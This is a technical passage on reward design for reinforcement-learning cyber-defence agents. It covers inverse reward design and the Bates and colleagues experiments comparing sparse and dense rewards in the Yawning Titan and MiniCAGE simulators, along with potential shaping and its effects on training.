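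She could instead minimise the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under whichever reward turns out to be true. The intended defence falls short by at most 3.25 points, when c = 1.64. Abandoning the machine falls short by up to 4.97, when c = 0. By this standard she should keep defending. Even if she doesn't choose a reward, she must still choose a convention, because "worst case" has two meanings that give opposite advice.

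The feasible set also needs limits, because the possible loss is unbounded without a fixed scale. For the noisy defender, V(Clean) − V(Compromised) can take any value, so blocking could be arbitrarily good or bad. If the designer assumes that a clean machine is worth more than a compromised one, blocking is an improvement under every remaining reward, and the designer needs no further rule. The designer can't infer this assumption from the log, but it is much easier to defend than an exact value for waiting.

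### A written reward as evidence

The same approach works when the designer writes a reward by hand instead of inferring it from a log. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what she wants, because she had only certain situations in mind when she wrote it. In their model, she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w for the true ones, the probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

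exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over true ones.

The agents trained with c = 0.5 and c = 1 behave identically in training, so the method gives the same result for either penalty. That is appropriate if the designers adjusted their penalties by trial and error until the agent behaved well. But if one of them set hers by measuring what an hour of downtime costs her company, the method discards that measurement.

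The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because the probability of one written reward depends on the behaviour that every alternative reward would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling alternatives or by treating the trained agent's behaviour as if it came from an expert and applying maximum-entropy IRL to it.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a grid world whose designer wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training maps contain dirt and grass. The test maps also contain lava, which the designer forgot to account for. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the method's distribution over possible rewards remains uncertain about lava, and the robot plans for the worst reward in a sample from that distribution. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward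 literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor features, none of which identified lava. The improvement was harder to achieve when a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the familiar types, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Worst-case planning again required a reference point to compare plans against. If the features are shifted so that one option scores zero under every candidate reward, a worst-case planner takes that option unless another is better under all of them. Yet the shift doesn't change the ranking of the options under any candidate reward. The researchers tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each plan with average behaviour in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

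They also note that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, because both are new. A network defender built this way might refuse an unfamiliar tool that blocks attacks. The anchored agent makes the same mistake for a different reason. Their remedy is to ask the designer more questions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer (2018)*, the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the rewards are combined as independent evidence. If she also wrote a reward for the attacker with p = 0.9, and it produced the intended defence, that would suggest the true penalty is below 0.99. The 2017 experiments assumed rewards that are linear in the features. *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)* drops this assumption for the true reward and requires only a prior and a workable way to update it.

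### When a convention is enough

There is a practical case for selection rules, because training software accepts only one reward and a statistician can't bound an estimate's error without specifying what it estimates. The least-squares rule provides such a target, but its error bounds limit the distance to the canonical reward, which may be far from the expert's own.

The choice is also harmless if the agent will work in the same environment as the expert. The four rewards in the table even lead to the same predictions after some changes. If management deducts an extra point for every restore, the predicted rate at which the defender restores compromised machines falls from 90% to 85% under all four. This is because they differ only by shaping, which has no effect while the transition probabilities stay the same, whatever known amount the designer adds to the reward. Rawat and Rust cite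 economists who have identified other forecasts that don't depend on which feasible reward is chosen.

Choosing one reward can benefit large applications. Rawat and Rust describe how Google inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16% to 24%. The recommendations mostly apply to the same road network where the drivers revealed their preferences.

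Critics object to using the chosen reward elsewhere. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason, and the same objection applies to the other rules. They select a reward by preferring wide margins, randomness or small numbers, but only evidence about the expert could properly settle the choice. Shehab and colleagues, who propose two such rules, acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to select a reward and that the intended use often guides the choice. They cite work by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) that chooses the best reward for a stated application, even if it lies outside the feasible set.

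For a network defender, the intended use nearly always involves some change, such as a faster attacker, a new subnet or a new tool. Suppose a designer plans to add blocking to the one-machine network. All four rewards match the log perfectly, but whether her agent would use blocking depends on the rule she uses to choose among them.

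## Experiments with sparse and dense rewards in simulated networks

Designers of cyber gyms usually write the reward by hand instead of inferring it from an expert, and by convention they put a number on almost everything that can happen. Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023), in *Defending the unknown*, describe the reward that comes with Yawning Titan. The defender loses 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a fake machine to slow the attacker, 1 for restoring a machine and 0.5 for reducing a machine's vulnerability. It earns 0.5 points for doing nothing, but loses points for it when many machines are infected. In their experiments the defender also gained 100 points for surviving 500 steps and lost 100 if the attacker took over 80% of the network.

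This is a dense reward. A sparse reward is zero except for a few outcomes, for example one point whenever a step ends with a clean network. Dense rewards give the learning algorithm more feedback, but setting their values requires judgements, such as that isolating one machine is as bad as restoring ten. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates and colleagues tested whether agents defend better when trained with dense or sparse rewards.

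### Two earlier experiments

The same three researchers had already tried changing the numbers in a dense reward in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023). They retrained the winning agent from CAGE 2 on altered rewards and scored every version on the original reward. They trained each version 15 times for 75,000 incidents, separately against B-line and Meander.

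Against B-line, changing the size of the penalties made no significant difference, and agents trained on every version of the reward lost about 16 points per 100 steps. Against Meander, agents lost 17.0 points when trained on the original reward, 17.2 when all penalties were multiplied by ten, and 43.7 when all penalties were divided by ten. Dividing by ten doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the extra loss must have come from training. Agents lost 42.2 points when the larger penalties were multiplied by ten but the smallest was left at 0.1.

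Adding 0.1 or 1 point to every step that would otherwise score zero changed the results little. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, made them slightly worse. One weakness of the design is that the original reward was both one of the rewards being compared and the measure used to evaluate them all.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, replaced that measure with a count of compromised machines. In the Yawning Titan simulator, they compared three rewards: a bonus for a clean network, a penalty for a fully compromised network and a penalty for each compromised machine. When the attacker moved first in each step and the defender could only scan or restore, defenders trained with the bonus achieved the best possible average score at every network size from 2 to 50 machines. Those trained with the per-machine penalty did so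 only on the two-machine network. The researchers describe their measure as a flat −1 for any step with a compromise, but scores as low as −26.48 show that it already counted machines.

The 2026 study added two more rewards, another turn order, a second learning algorithm and a second gym. It took about 1,478 processor days.

### The two gyms

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes Yawning Titan, a simulator designed to be simple enough for quick experiments. It leaves out operating systems and passwords. Each machine has a vulnerability v between 0 and 1, the attacker has a skill r, and an ordinary attack succeeds with probability r²/(r + 1 − v). An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore has a 25% chance against a machine with v = 0.5 and a 50% chance if v = 1.

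Bates and colleagues set v to 1 and assumed an attacker that never fails. Their networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines, arranged in a chain with a fixed entry point. The attacker spreads along the chain from machines it already holds. It attacks in 90% of steps and otherwise does nothing. With the basic actions, the defender can scan the network or restore a machine. The extended actions add a decoy, which can stop an attack before it succeeds.

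The other gym, MiniCAGE, is a version of CAGE 2 with five user machines, three enterprise servers, four machines in the operational subnet and the defender's own machine. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) made it up to about 950 times faster than the original when running many simulations in parallel. They also list bugs in the original. Some compromises went undetected, and only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty, so earlier agents had trained on a somewhat different reward from the published one. To check their version, they ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both simulators and found nearly identical total rewards. In this gym, the 2026 experiments used only the B-line attacker.

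For each reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 incidents of 100 steps. Most agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The researchers repeated many of the experiments with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action.

### Five versions of "keep the network clean"

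| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
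| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

In MiniCAGE, "no machine" presumably leaves out the attacker's first foothold.

The sparse positive reward is sparse in that very few network states earn a point. In a network of 50 machines, only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible patterns of clean and compromised machines does. But a good defender can keep the network in that state and earn the point at nearly every step.

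Most of these rewards are not mathematically equivalent. They are rival translations of the same sentence into numbers. For example, suppose that in a network of ten machines one defence leaves exactly one machine compromised at the end of every step. Another leaves none compromised in half the steps and all ten in the other half. Over 100 steps, ignoring discounting and the cost of actions, the totals are:

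| Reward | One machine always compromised | None or all ten, half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0 | 50 |
| Sparse negative | 0 | −50 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0 | 0 |
| Dense negative | −100 | −500 |

The erratic defence scores higher under the sparse positive reward, the steady one scores higher under the two purely negative rewards, and they score equally under the combined reward. Rescaling and potential shaping don't change the ranking of policies, so they can't turn one of these rewards into another.

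The same defence can still be optimal under different rewards. If the defender can end every step with a clean network, doing so is optimal under the sparse positive, sparse positive-negative and dense negative rewards. It is also optimal under the sparse negative reward, but so are many much worse defences.

### Counting compromises within a step

To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues needed a score that was independent of those rewards. A simple count of compromised machines at the end of each step would miss many attacks. Andrew and colleagues explain that in the standard version of Yawning Titan, the attacker moves first, then the defender moves, and then the simulator computes the reward. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward for the state of the network is the same as if no attack had happened.

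The ground truth score therefore counts the compromised machines twice, once between the two moves and once at the end, and takes the larger number:

Score(t) = max(number compromised between the moves, number compromised at the end).

If an attack raises the number of compromised machines from two to three and a restore brings it back to two, the score for that step is 3. Scores are averaged over all steps, and lower is better. An attacker that moves first and strikes in 90% of steps always compromises one machine in those steps, so no defence can average less than 0.9. A defender that moves first and has decoys can block every attack and score 0.

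Bates and colleagues also support their score by arguing that the usual measure, the average total reward per incident, correlates poorly with it. Their numbers for this are hard to accept. With basic actions and the attacker moving first, agents trained on the dense negative reward have an average total of −647, which means about 6.5 compromised machines at the end of each step. The same agents have a ground truth score of 3.2, but by definition that score can't be lower than the end-of-step count, so the two figures can't describe the same incidents. The case for the score doesn't depend on these figures, because the order of moves alone shows that an end-of-step reward misses some compromises.

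The score is also incomplete, because it gives a user's laptop and the operational server equal weight and does not measure how often the defender wipes machines that people are using.

### Results in Yawning Titan

The table gives the ground truth scores of PPO agents with the extended actions, averaged over all five network sizes. In the mixed order, the attacker and defender alternate moving first from step to step, starting with one chosen at random.

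| Reward | All orders | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

Agents trained on the two best sparse rewards left fewer than half as many machines compromised as those trained on the dense rewards. The difference comes mainly from large networks. In two-machine networks, all five rewards gave scores between 0.60 and 1.19. In 50-machine networks, the sparse positive-negative reward gave a score of 6.58, while the dense rewards gave scores of 16 to 18.

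The row for the complex dense reward contains an error. It gives an overall average of 6.21, but the scores for the three turn orders average 7.63, as do those for the five network sizes. One of the network-size scores is 8.73 compromised machines in a network that has only five. If the true score for that network were 1.65, the overall average would be 6.21, so the reported average may well be right and the turn-order scores too high. The reward's ranking against the two best sparse rewards is the same whichever average is correct.

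The advantage of sparse rewards is clearer in the number of successful training runs than in the averages. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward and all 25 trained on the sparse positive-negative reward reached the best possible score, while no agent trained on either dense reward did. With the basic actions, two agents trained on the dense negative reward and four trained on the complex one succeeded.

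In this setting, the dense negative reward has the same optimal behaviour as the two sparse rewards when the network starts clean, so the failure of its agents can't be due to a worse description of the goal. When the defender moves first, the attacker has the last move of each step and can only add to the number of compromised machines, so the end-of-step count is always the larger one. This makes the dense negative reward exactly the ground truth score with a minus sign, yet agents trained on it averaged 2.98, while those trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 0.27.

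Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards inferior solutions because they assign arbitrary values to states and actions. That may be true of the complex dense reward, but it doesn't explain the results for the dense negative one. The difference must arise during learning. The researchers also shifted the sparse positive reward by various constants and confirmed that its positive sign doesn't cause the difference.

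The choice of algorithm also matters. With DQN, the average score fell from 6.29 to 3.80 for the dense negative reward and from 2.00 to 1.12 for the sparse positive-negative reward. The sparse rewards still did better overall, but when the defender moved first, the dense negative reward had the lowest and therefore best score, at 0.77, compared with 1.25 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 2.12 for the sparse positive reward.

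The researchers also report that training is more reliable with sparse rewards. They found that performance within a run fluctuated 20 to 30 times more with dense rewards. However, they calculated this from each agent's own training reward and describe no adjustment for scale. Over an incident with 50 machines, the dense negative reward can vary by 5,000 points and the sparse positive reward by only 100, so part of the gap may be due to scale. To compare variation between runs, they subtracted the mean from each run's result and divided by the standard deviation before measuring the spread. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 25 runs, this removes most of the variation they wanted to measure. The counts of optimal runs are better evidence of reliability.

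### The effect of turn order

The order of moves can decide which reward is best. When the defender has only the basic actions and moves first, it can't prevent an attack, so a step ends with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. Even a perfect defender then earns the sparse positive reward in only one step out of ten, and a poor one hardly ever earns it. Bates and colleagues already gave this explanation for the reward's poor performance here in the 2025 version of the study.

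From ten machines upwards, the dense negative reward wins this comparison:

| Machines | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The complex dense reward also beats the sparse positive one at 50 machines, with a score of 8.77. Bates and colleagues list a score of 14.31 for the sparse positive-negative reward, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point, because their averages over network sizes and turn orders both imply a score of about 1.43. So the dense rewards clearly beat only one of the two leading sparse rewards in this setting. The penalty for a fully compromised network seems to help when the bonus for a clean one is rare.

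Giving the defender decoys reverses the result. The defender can now protect the entry point before the attacker moves, so it can keep the network clean in every step. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward reached a perfect score of 0 for every network size up to 20 machines, and 23 of the 25 agents did so with 50 machines.

The mixed order is the hardest, because the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. With the basic actions, a defender who repairs all damage as soon as its turns allow averages a peak of 1.35 compromised machines per step. In steps where the attacker moves first, the peak averages 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, because the attack at the end of the previous step is still unrepaired. In the other steps it averages 0.9. In networks of ten machines, agents trained on either of the two leading sparse rewards matched the 1.35 average. In networks of 50 machines, agents trained on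 the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 13.57, although the best of them reached 1.34. Those trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 30.86, and even the best scored 25.02. A designer who trained only one agent could therefore get anything from an almost perfect defender to one that loses most of the network.

Bates and colleagues consider the mixed order the most realistic, since a defender can't know when an attacker will act. But real attackers don't take turns. In their guidelines for building cyber gyms, Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid turns where possible and otherwise to test how sensitive a trained policy is to the order of turns. They also note that defensive actions take anywhere from seconds to many minutes, whereas the discount factor is usually applied as if every step took the same time.

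### Restoring on every step

According to Bates and colleagues, sparse rewards can produce agents that make sparing use of costly actions even though no penalty tells them to. In Yawning Titan this depends on who moves first. The table shows the average number of restores per 100 steps for agents with the extended actions:

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
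| Sparse positive | 100 | 0.6 | 59 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 33 | 74 |
| Dense negative | 88 | 60 | 89 |
| Complex dense | 81 | 41 | 81 |

When the attacker moves first, the agents trained on the two leading sparse rewards restore a machine on every step. This makes sense because the attacker can enter a clean network only through the entry point. A defender that restores that machine after each of the attacker's moves ends every step with a clean network and doesn't need to look at the alerts. In about 10 of the 100 steps the attacker has done nothing, so the restore is unnecessary.

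The rewards do not penalize needless actions. This corresponds to c = 0 in the one-machine example, where needless restores score the same as waiting. In a real company, wiping the same machine at every step would put it out of service, yet the agent would still get the best possible ground truth score. When the defender moves first, the sparse positive agents hardly restore at all, but they place a decoy in 99 of 100 steps, which their reward also does not penalize. They rarely restore because they have a better action available.

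### Why the sparse penalty fails

The sparse negative reward did worst in almost every setting, even though it is as simple as the sparse positive one. In Yawning Titan it deducts a point only if every machine is compromised, so it doesn't distinguish a clean network of 50 machines from one in which the attacker holds 49. When the attacker moves first, a defender who restores any one compromised machine per step never loses a point. Such a defence is optimal under this reward, which is therefore close to the all-zero reward.

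It also gives the learning algorithm very little information. An attacker who takes one machine at a time and attacks in 90% of steps needs about 56 steps to take all 50, even if the defender does nothing. An agent that restores machines at random will rarely receive the penalty. Bates and colleagues add that the penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves, because it loses the whole network less often. A better defender earns the sparse positive reward more often.

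In MiniCAGE, the sparse negative reward is based on a more sensible goal, protecting the operational server from disruption. Yet agents trained on it suffered 4.93 disruptions per incident, compared with 0.28 for the sparse positive agents, whose reward doesn't include disruption. The sparse negative reward is hard to learn from because a defender has to connect a rare disruption with the many earlier moves that could have prevented it.

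### Results in MiniCAGE

The differences between the other rewards are much smaller in this gym. An intrusion here means the attacker gains full control of a machine. All figures except the two scores are averages per 100-step incident.

| Reward | Ground truth score | Score in the worst 5% | Server disruptions | Intrusions on enterprise servers | Intrusions on the operational server | Intrusions on user machines | Restores |
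|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 20.64 | 66 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 3.94 | 22.16 | 75 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 21.80 | 8.12 | 4.20 | 86 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 2.25 | 11.55 | 1.07 | 29 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but its lead over the standard reward is only 0.12 machines, and the 95% confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. The order is the same for DQN agents, at 1.48 and 1.57.

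In the worst 5% of incidents the order is reversed, with the sparse positive agents averaging 3.11 compromised machines and the standard agents 2.02. The sparse positive agents also let the attacker disrupt the operational server in about one in four incidents, compared with one in 33 for the standard agents. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce lower-risk agents and that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The MiniCAGE results don't support either claim, because the advantage is smaller and the bad outcomes are worse in this gym, even though it is the more realistic of the two.

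The strongest point in favour of the sparse positive reward is that its agents stop the attacker close to its starting point. They allow fewer than two intrusions on the enterprise and operational servers per incident, while the standard agents allow about 30. They direct 63 of their 66 restores at user machines, which are near where the attacker starts, while the standard agents direct 57 of their 86 at the enterprise servers. Bates and colleagues suspect that the standard reward causes this because it penalises a restore more than the loss of a user machine but less than the loss of an enterprise server. An agent that follows these penalties will give up the user machines and defend the servers, although the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers.

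Intrusion counts need careful interpretation. The sparse negative agents have by far the worst ground truth score but the fewest intrusions, about 15 in total, presumably because an attacker who is never evicted has no need to break in again. For the standard agents, a high count on the enterprise servers goes with frequent restores there, so many of these intrusions were probably short.

The 2026 standard agents lost 0.99 points per step under their own reward, or 99 per incident. In 2023, the retrained CAGE 2 winner that Bates and colleagues used as a baseline lost only 16 points per incident to the same attacker under the same scoring rules. Each restore is penalised by a point, so the baseline can't have made more than 16 per incident, whereas the standard agents made 86. The simulators differ slightly, and the baseline trained for three times as many incidents with settings chosen for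 this task. But the comparison shows that the standard reward strongly favours a defence with few restores and that the standard agents had not found it. Their heavy use of restores therefore results from incomplete training as well as from the reward, and 1.41 may be far from what agents can achieve with the standard reward.

The sparse agents do nearly as well under the standard reward as the agents trained on it. The sparse positive-negative agents lose 1.01 points per step on average. The sparse positive agents lose 1.37, but their median loss is 0.97, which is better than the standard agents' 1.09. They usually do slightly better than the standard agents but occasionally do much worse. Bates and colleagues attribute the bad cases to the 10-point penalty for disrupting the operational server. But by their counts, the extra disruptions account for only about 2.5 points per incident, out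 of a gap of 38, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The combined reward adds a penalty for server disruption to the sparse positive reward, yet its agents allowed about nine times as many disruptions as agents trained on the sparse positive reward alone. An optimal agent would be unlikely to respond to an added penalty this way. The researchers suggest that better settings for the learning algorithm might help the sparse agents protect the server. Another possible explanation they offer is that the safest way to protect the server is to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there, but they reject this as a strategy for real networks. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the enterprise machines are worth to the company, and none of the experiment's rewards were based on a company's estimate of its losses.

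### Stated limits

Bates and colleagues acknowledge most of the general limits. Both gyms leave out much of what happens in a real network, and their attackers follow fixed scripts, while real attackers adapt. The researchers mostly used default settings for the two algorithms. Their dense rewards are typical of current gyms but exclude some designs, such as potential shaping and rewards written by language models. They leave open whether anyone can find a useful potential for a defender with incomplete alerts. Computing the ground truth score requires knowing every machine's true state, so researchers can use it to design rewards in a simulator but not to monitor a defender in a real network.

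Hicks and colleagues nevertheless recommend sparse rewards where possible, tied to a few goals that the agent can feasibly reach, and suggest starting with small networks if a large one gives too little signal. Their advice does not independently confirm the main result, because it rests on experiments by Bates and Hicks, who also co-wrote the guidelines. The guidelines also advise designers to check which machines the attacker reaches and how the defender responds, as well as the reward. These checks reveal an agent that restores a machine on every step.

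The most important condition is that each incident begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent starts at or near its goal and can collect the bonus before it has learned anything. Bates and colleagues say this is part of why sparse rewards work here, and they don't claim that such rewards are better in general. A defender that takes over a network an attacker has held for months may have to clean dozens of machines before it earns its first point.

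## Why rewards with the same optimum train different agents

The sparse positive reward is 1 for each step that ends with a clean network and 0 for any other step. Subtracting 1 at every step changes these values to 0 and −1. Episodes in Yawning Titan last 100 steps, so every policy's total falls by 100 and the ranking of policies stays the same. Yet when Bates and colleagues trained agents on both versions, the shifted reward produced an optimal defender twice as often in one setting. This is possible because the theorems on equivalent rewards describe the optimal policy, and training can stop before reaching it.

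### Adding a constant

The test used networks of ten machines and 25 training runs for each reward. The researchers also added 10 to the dense negative reward, so it gives 1 point for each clean machine. The table shows how many runs were optimal, with the average ground truth score in brackets (lower is better). The researchers did not count optimal runs for the mixed order.

| Actions and turn order | Sparse positive | Sparse positive, minus 1 | Dense negative | Dense negative, plus 10 |
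|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, attacker first | 25 (0.90) | 25 (0.90) | 12 (1.57) | 15 (1.49) |
| Basic, defender first | 10 (3.91) | 20 (2.61) | 15 (1.76) | 17 (1.25) |
| Basic, mixed | (1.35) | (1.35) | (6.85) | (6.43) |
| Extended, attacker first | 25 (0.90) | 25 (0.90) | 7 (1.82) | 12 (1.64) |
| Extended, defender first | 25 (0) | 25 (0) | 4 (1.48) | 15 (1.15) |
| Extended, mixed | (0.99) | (1.22) | (6.33) | (6.80) |

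If the constant made no difference, a gap as large as 10 versus 20 would occur less than 1% of the time, although this is the largest gap from several comparisons for the sparse reward. In the extended mixed setting, the shift made the score slightly worse. For the dense reward, the biggest change was from 4 optimal runs to 15.

Bates and colleagues conclude that a positive sign does not explain the sparse rewards' success, and the table supports this. Across the four settings with counts, 85 and 95 of 100 runs were optimal under the two sparse rewards, compared with 38 and 59 under the two dense ones. The constant still matters, but no simple rule about sign predicts its effect, since subtracting it helped the sparse reward and adding it helped the dense one.

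The shift is safe only because all incidents have the same length. If an incident ended as soon as the attacker held every machine, a defender who couldn't keep the network clean would lose fewer points by letting the attacker take over quickly.

### Starting values

One way a constant can affect training is through the estimates an agent starts with. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate of Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s', the algorithm moves the estimate by a fraction α of its error:

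Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose every estimate starts at zero. If all rewards are negative, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent moves on to untried ones. If rewards are positive, the first action that earns something looks best, and the agent tends to repeat it. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to neural networks. Shifting rewards down encourages exploration, while shifting them up makes the agent conservative, which can help when it learns from a fixed set of recordings.

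Potential shaping works in the same way, as Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Take two learners. One receives the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and starts from some table of estimates. The other receives no shaping, but its starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Suppose they have had the same experience so far and their estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s). After the next step, the shaped learner's error is

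r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a),

and the other learner's error is

r + γ max[Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s') is the same for every action, so it comes out of the maximum and the two errors are equal. Both tables then change by the same amount, and by induction the difference between them stays at Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also choose alike if their choices depend only on differences between estimates, as they do when picking the best action or using the softmax rule.

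For example, suppose an agent in the one-machine network with c = 0.5 and α = 0.5 starts with all estimates at zero and tries restoring and waiting once each on a compromised machine. Without shaping, the estimates become −0.75 for restoring and −0.5 for waiting, so the agent prefers to wait. With Φ(Clean) = 1 and Φ(Compromised) = 0, they become −0.3 for restoring and −0.5 for waiting, so it prefers to restore. An unshaped agent gets the same two estimates if its initial estimates for a clean machine are 1 instead of 0.

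A potential is therefore only as useful as the starting values it is equivalent to, and a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are below the true ones, an agent may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the number of steps is only polynomial. For an agent that stores its values in a table, he recommends setting the starting values directly and leaving the reward unchanged.

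### Neural networks

A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so correcting its estimate in one state also changes its estimates in others. A designer also can't easily set its starting estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for neural networks. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for that equivalence "unrealistically strict".

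PPO, the algorithm behind most of the cyber-defence results, trains a policy that chooses actions together with a critic that estimates the value of each state. PPO uses these estimates to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the critic has to learn V without shaping and V − Φ with it. The policy would receive the same updates if the critic learned either function perfectly, so shaping helps or hurts depending on which is easier to learn. In the one-machine network, V is 1.03 higher for a clean machine than for a compromised one. With Φ(Clean) = 1, the gap shrinks to 0.03, so the critic has almost nothing to learn beyond a constant.

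The design of an agent's neural network can matter more than its reward. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes agents for CAGE 4 whose reward was the change in the health of their own part of the computer network. The change Φ(s') − Φ(s) equals the potential-shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), so this reward has the same optimal policies as one that scores health. Ordinary PPO agents trained on it reduced losses by only 5% relative to an undefended network, compared with 58% for PPO agents trained on the official reward. The new reward omits things that the official one scores, such as users' access to services, but this can't fully explain the gap, because agents with a graph-based neural network and a short list of actions also reached 58% with the new reward.

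### The size of updates

Training software usually limits how far the networks can change in one update. In the PPO implementation that Bates and colleagues used, one limit covers both the policy and the critic. When the critic is far off, its correction takes up most of the permitted change, and the policy hardly changes. Rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it can therefore also affect training this way. With γ = 0.99, adding −1 per step lowers every long-run value by 100, while a new critic's estimates are near zero.

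The researchers examined this by subtracting a constant c, ranging from −0.5 to 1.5, from the sparse positive reward (here c is not the restore penalty). The ratio of the size of the critic's corrections to that of the policy's was 4.3 at c = 0 and rose to 14.4 at c = 1.5. Under a shared limit, the policy would receive roughly 23% of the permitted change at c = 0 and 7% at c = 1.5.

They then gave the policy and critic separate networks and limits, and tuned some other settings. With the basic actions, nearly all the differences disappeared. When the defender moved first, all 25 runs were optimal for every constant except 1.5, where 24 were. With the standard software, 10 runs had been optimal for the unshifted reward, so changing the algorithm helped more than changing the constant. But the new version did worse with the extended actions and mixed order, where scores ranged from 2.02 to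 4.98, compared with 0.99 and 1.22 for the two sparse rewards under the standard software.

Bates and colleagues still suggest that the unshifted reward is especially easy to learn from, because a fully compromised network then has a value of zero, close to the critic's starting estimate. But a network that stays clean has a value of zero at c = 1, so by the same reasoning that reward should be easy to learn from too. With the extended actions, no constant was best in all three turn orders. The argument doesn't explain the original result either. With basic actions and the defender moving first, even a perfect defender earns about 10 points per incident under the original reward and loses about 90 under the shifted one. The shift therefore moves values further from zero, yet it doubled the number of optimal runs. Optimistic starting values might be responsible, but PPO doesn't choose actions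 by comparing Q-values, so that explanation is uncertain too.

### Tests of potential shaping

Bahrpeyma notes that the theorems show when shaping is safe but not when it helps, and that theoretical results on its benefits cover only particular methods. Most of what designers know about the benefits comes from experiments outside cyber defence.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They compared a basic reward with two versions that added guidance on posture, height and leg position. One rewarded the robot directly at every step for good posture, and the other used the same quantities as potentials. Over ten runs each, potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic reward. Performance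 with potentials also changed much less when the researchers varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. Direct rewards brought the robot's average height to 0.596 metres, near the suggested 0.6, while the robot trained with potentials ran at 0.639 metres. However, the researchers left the discount factor out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it, which formally gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimum.

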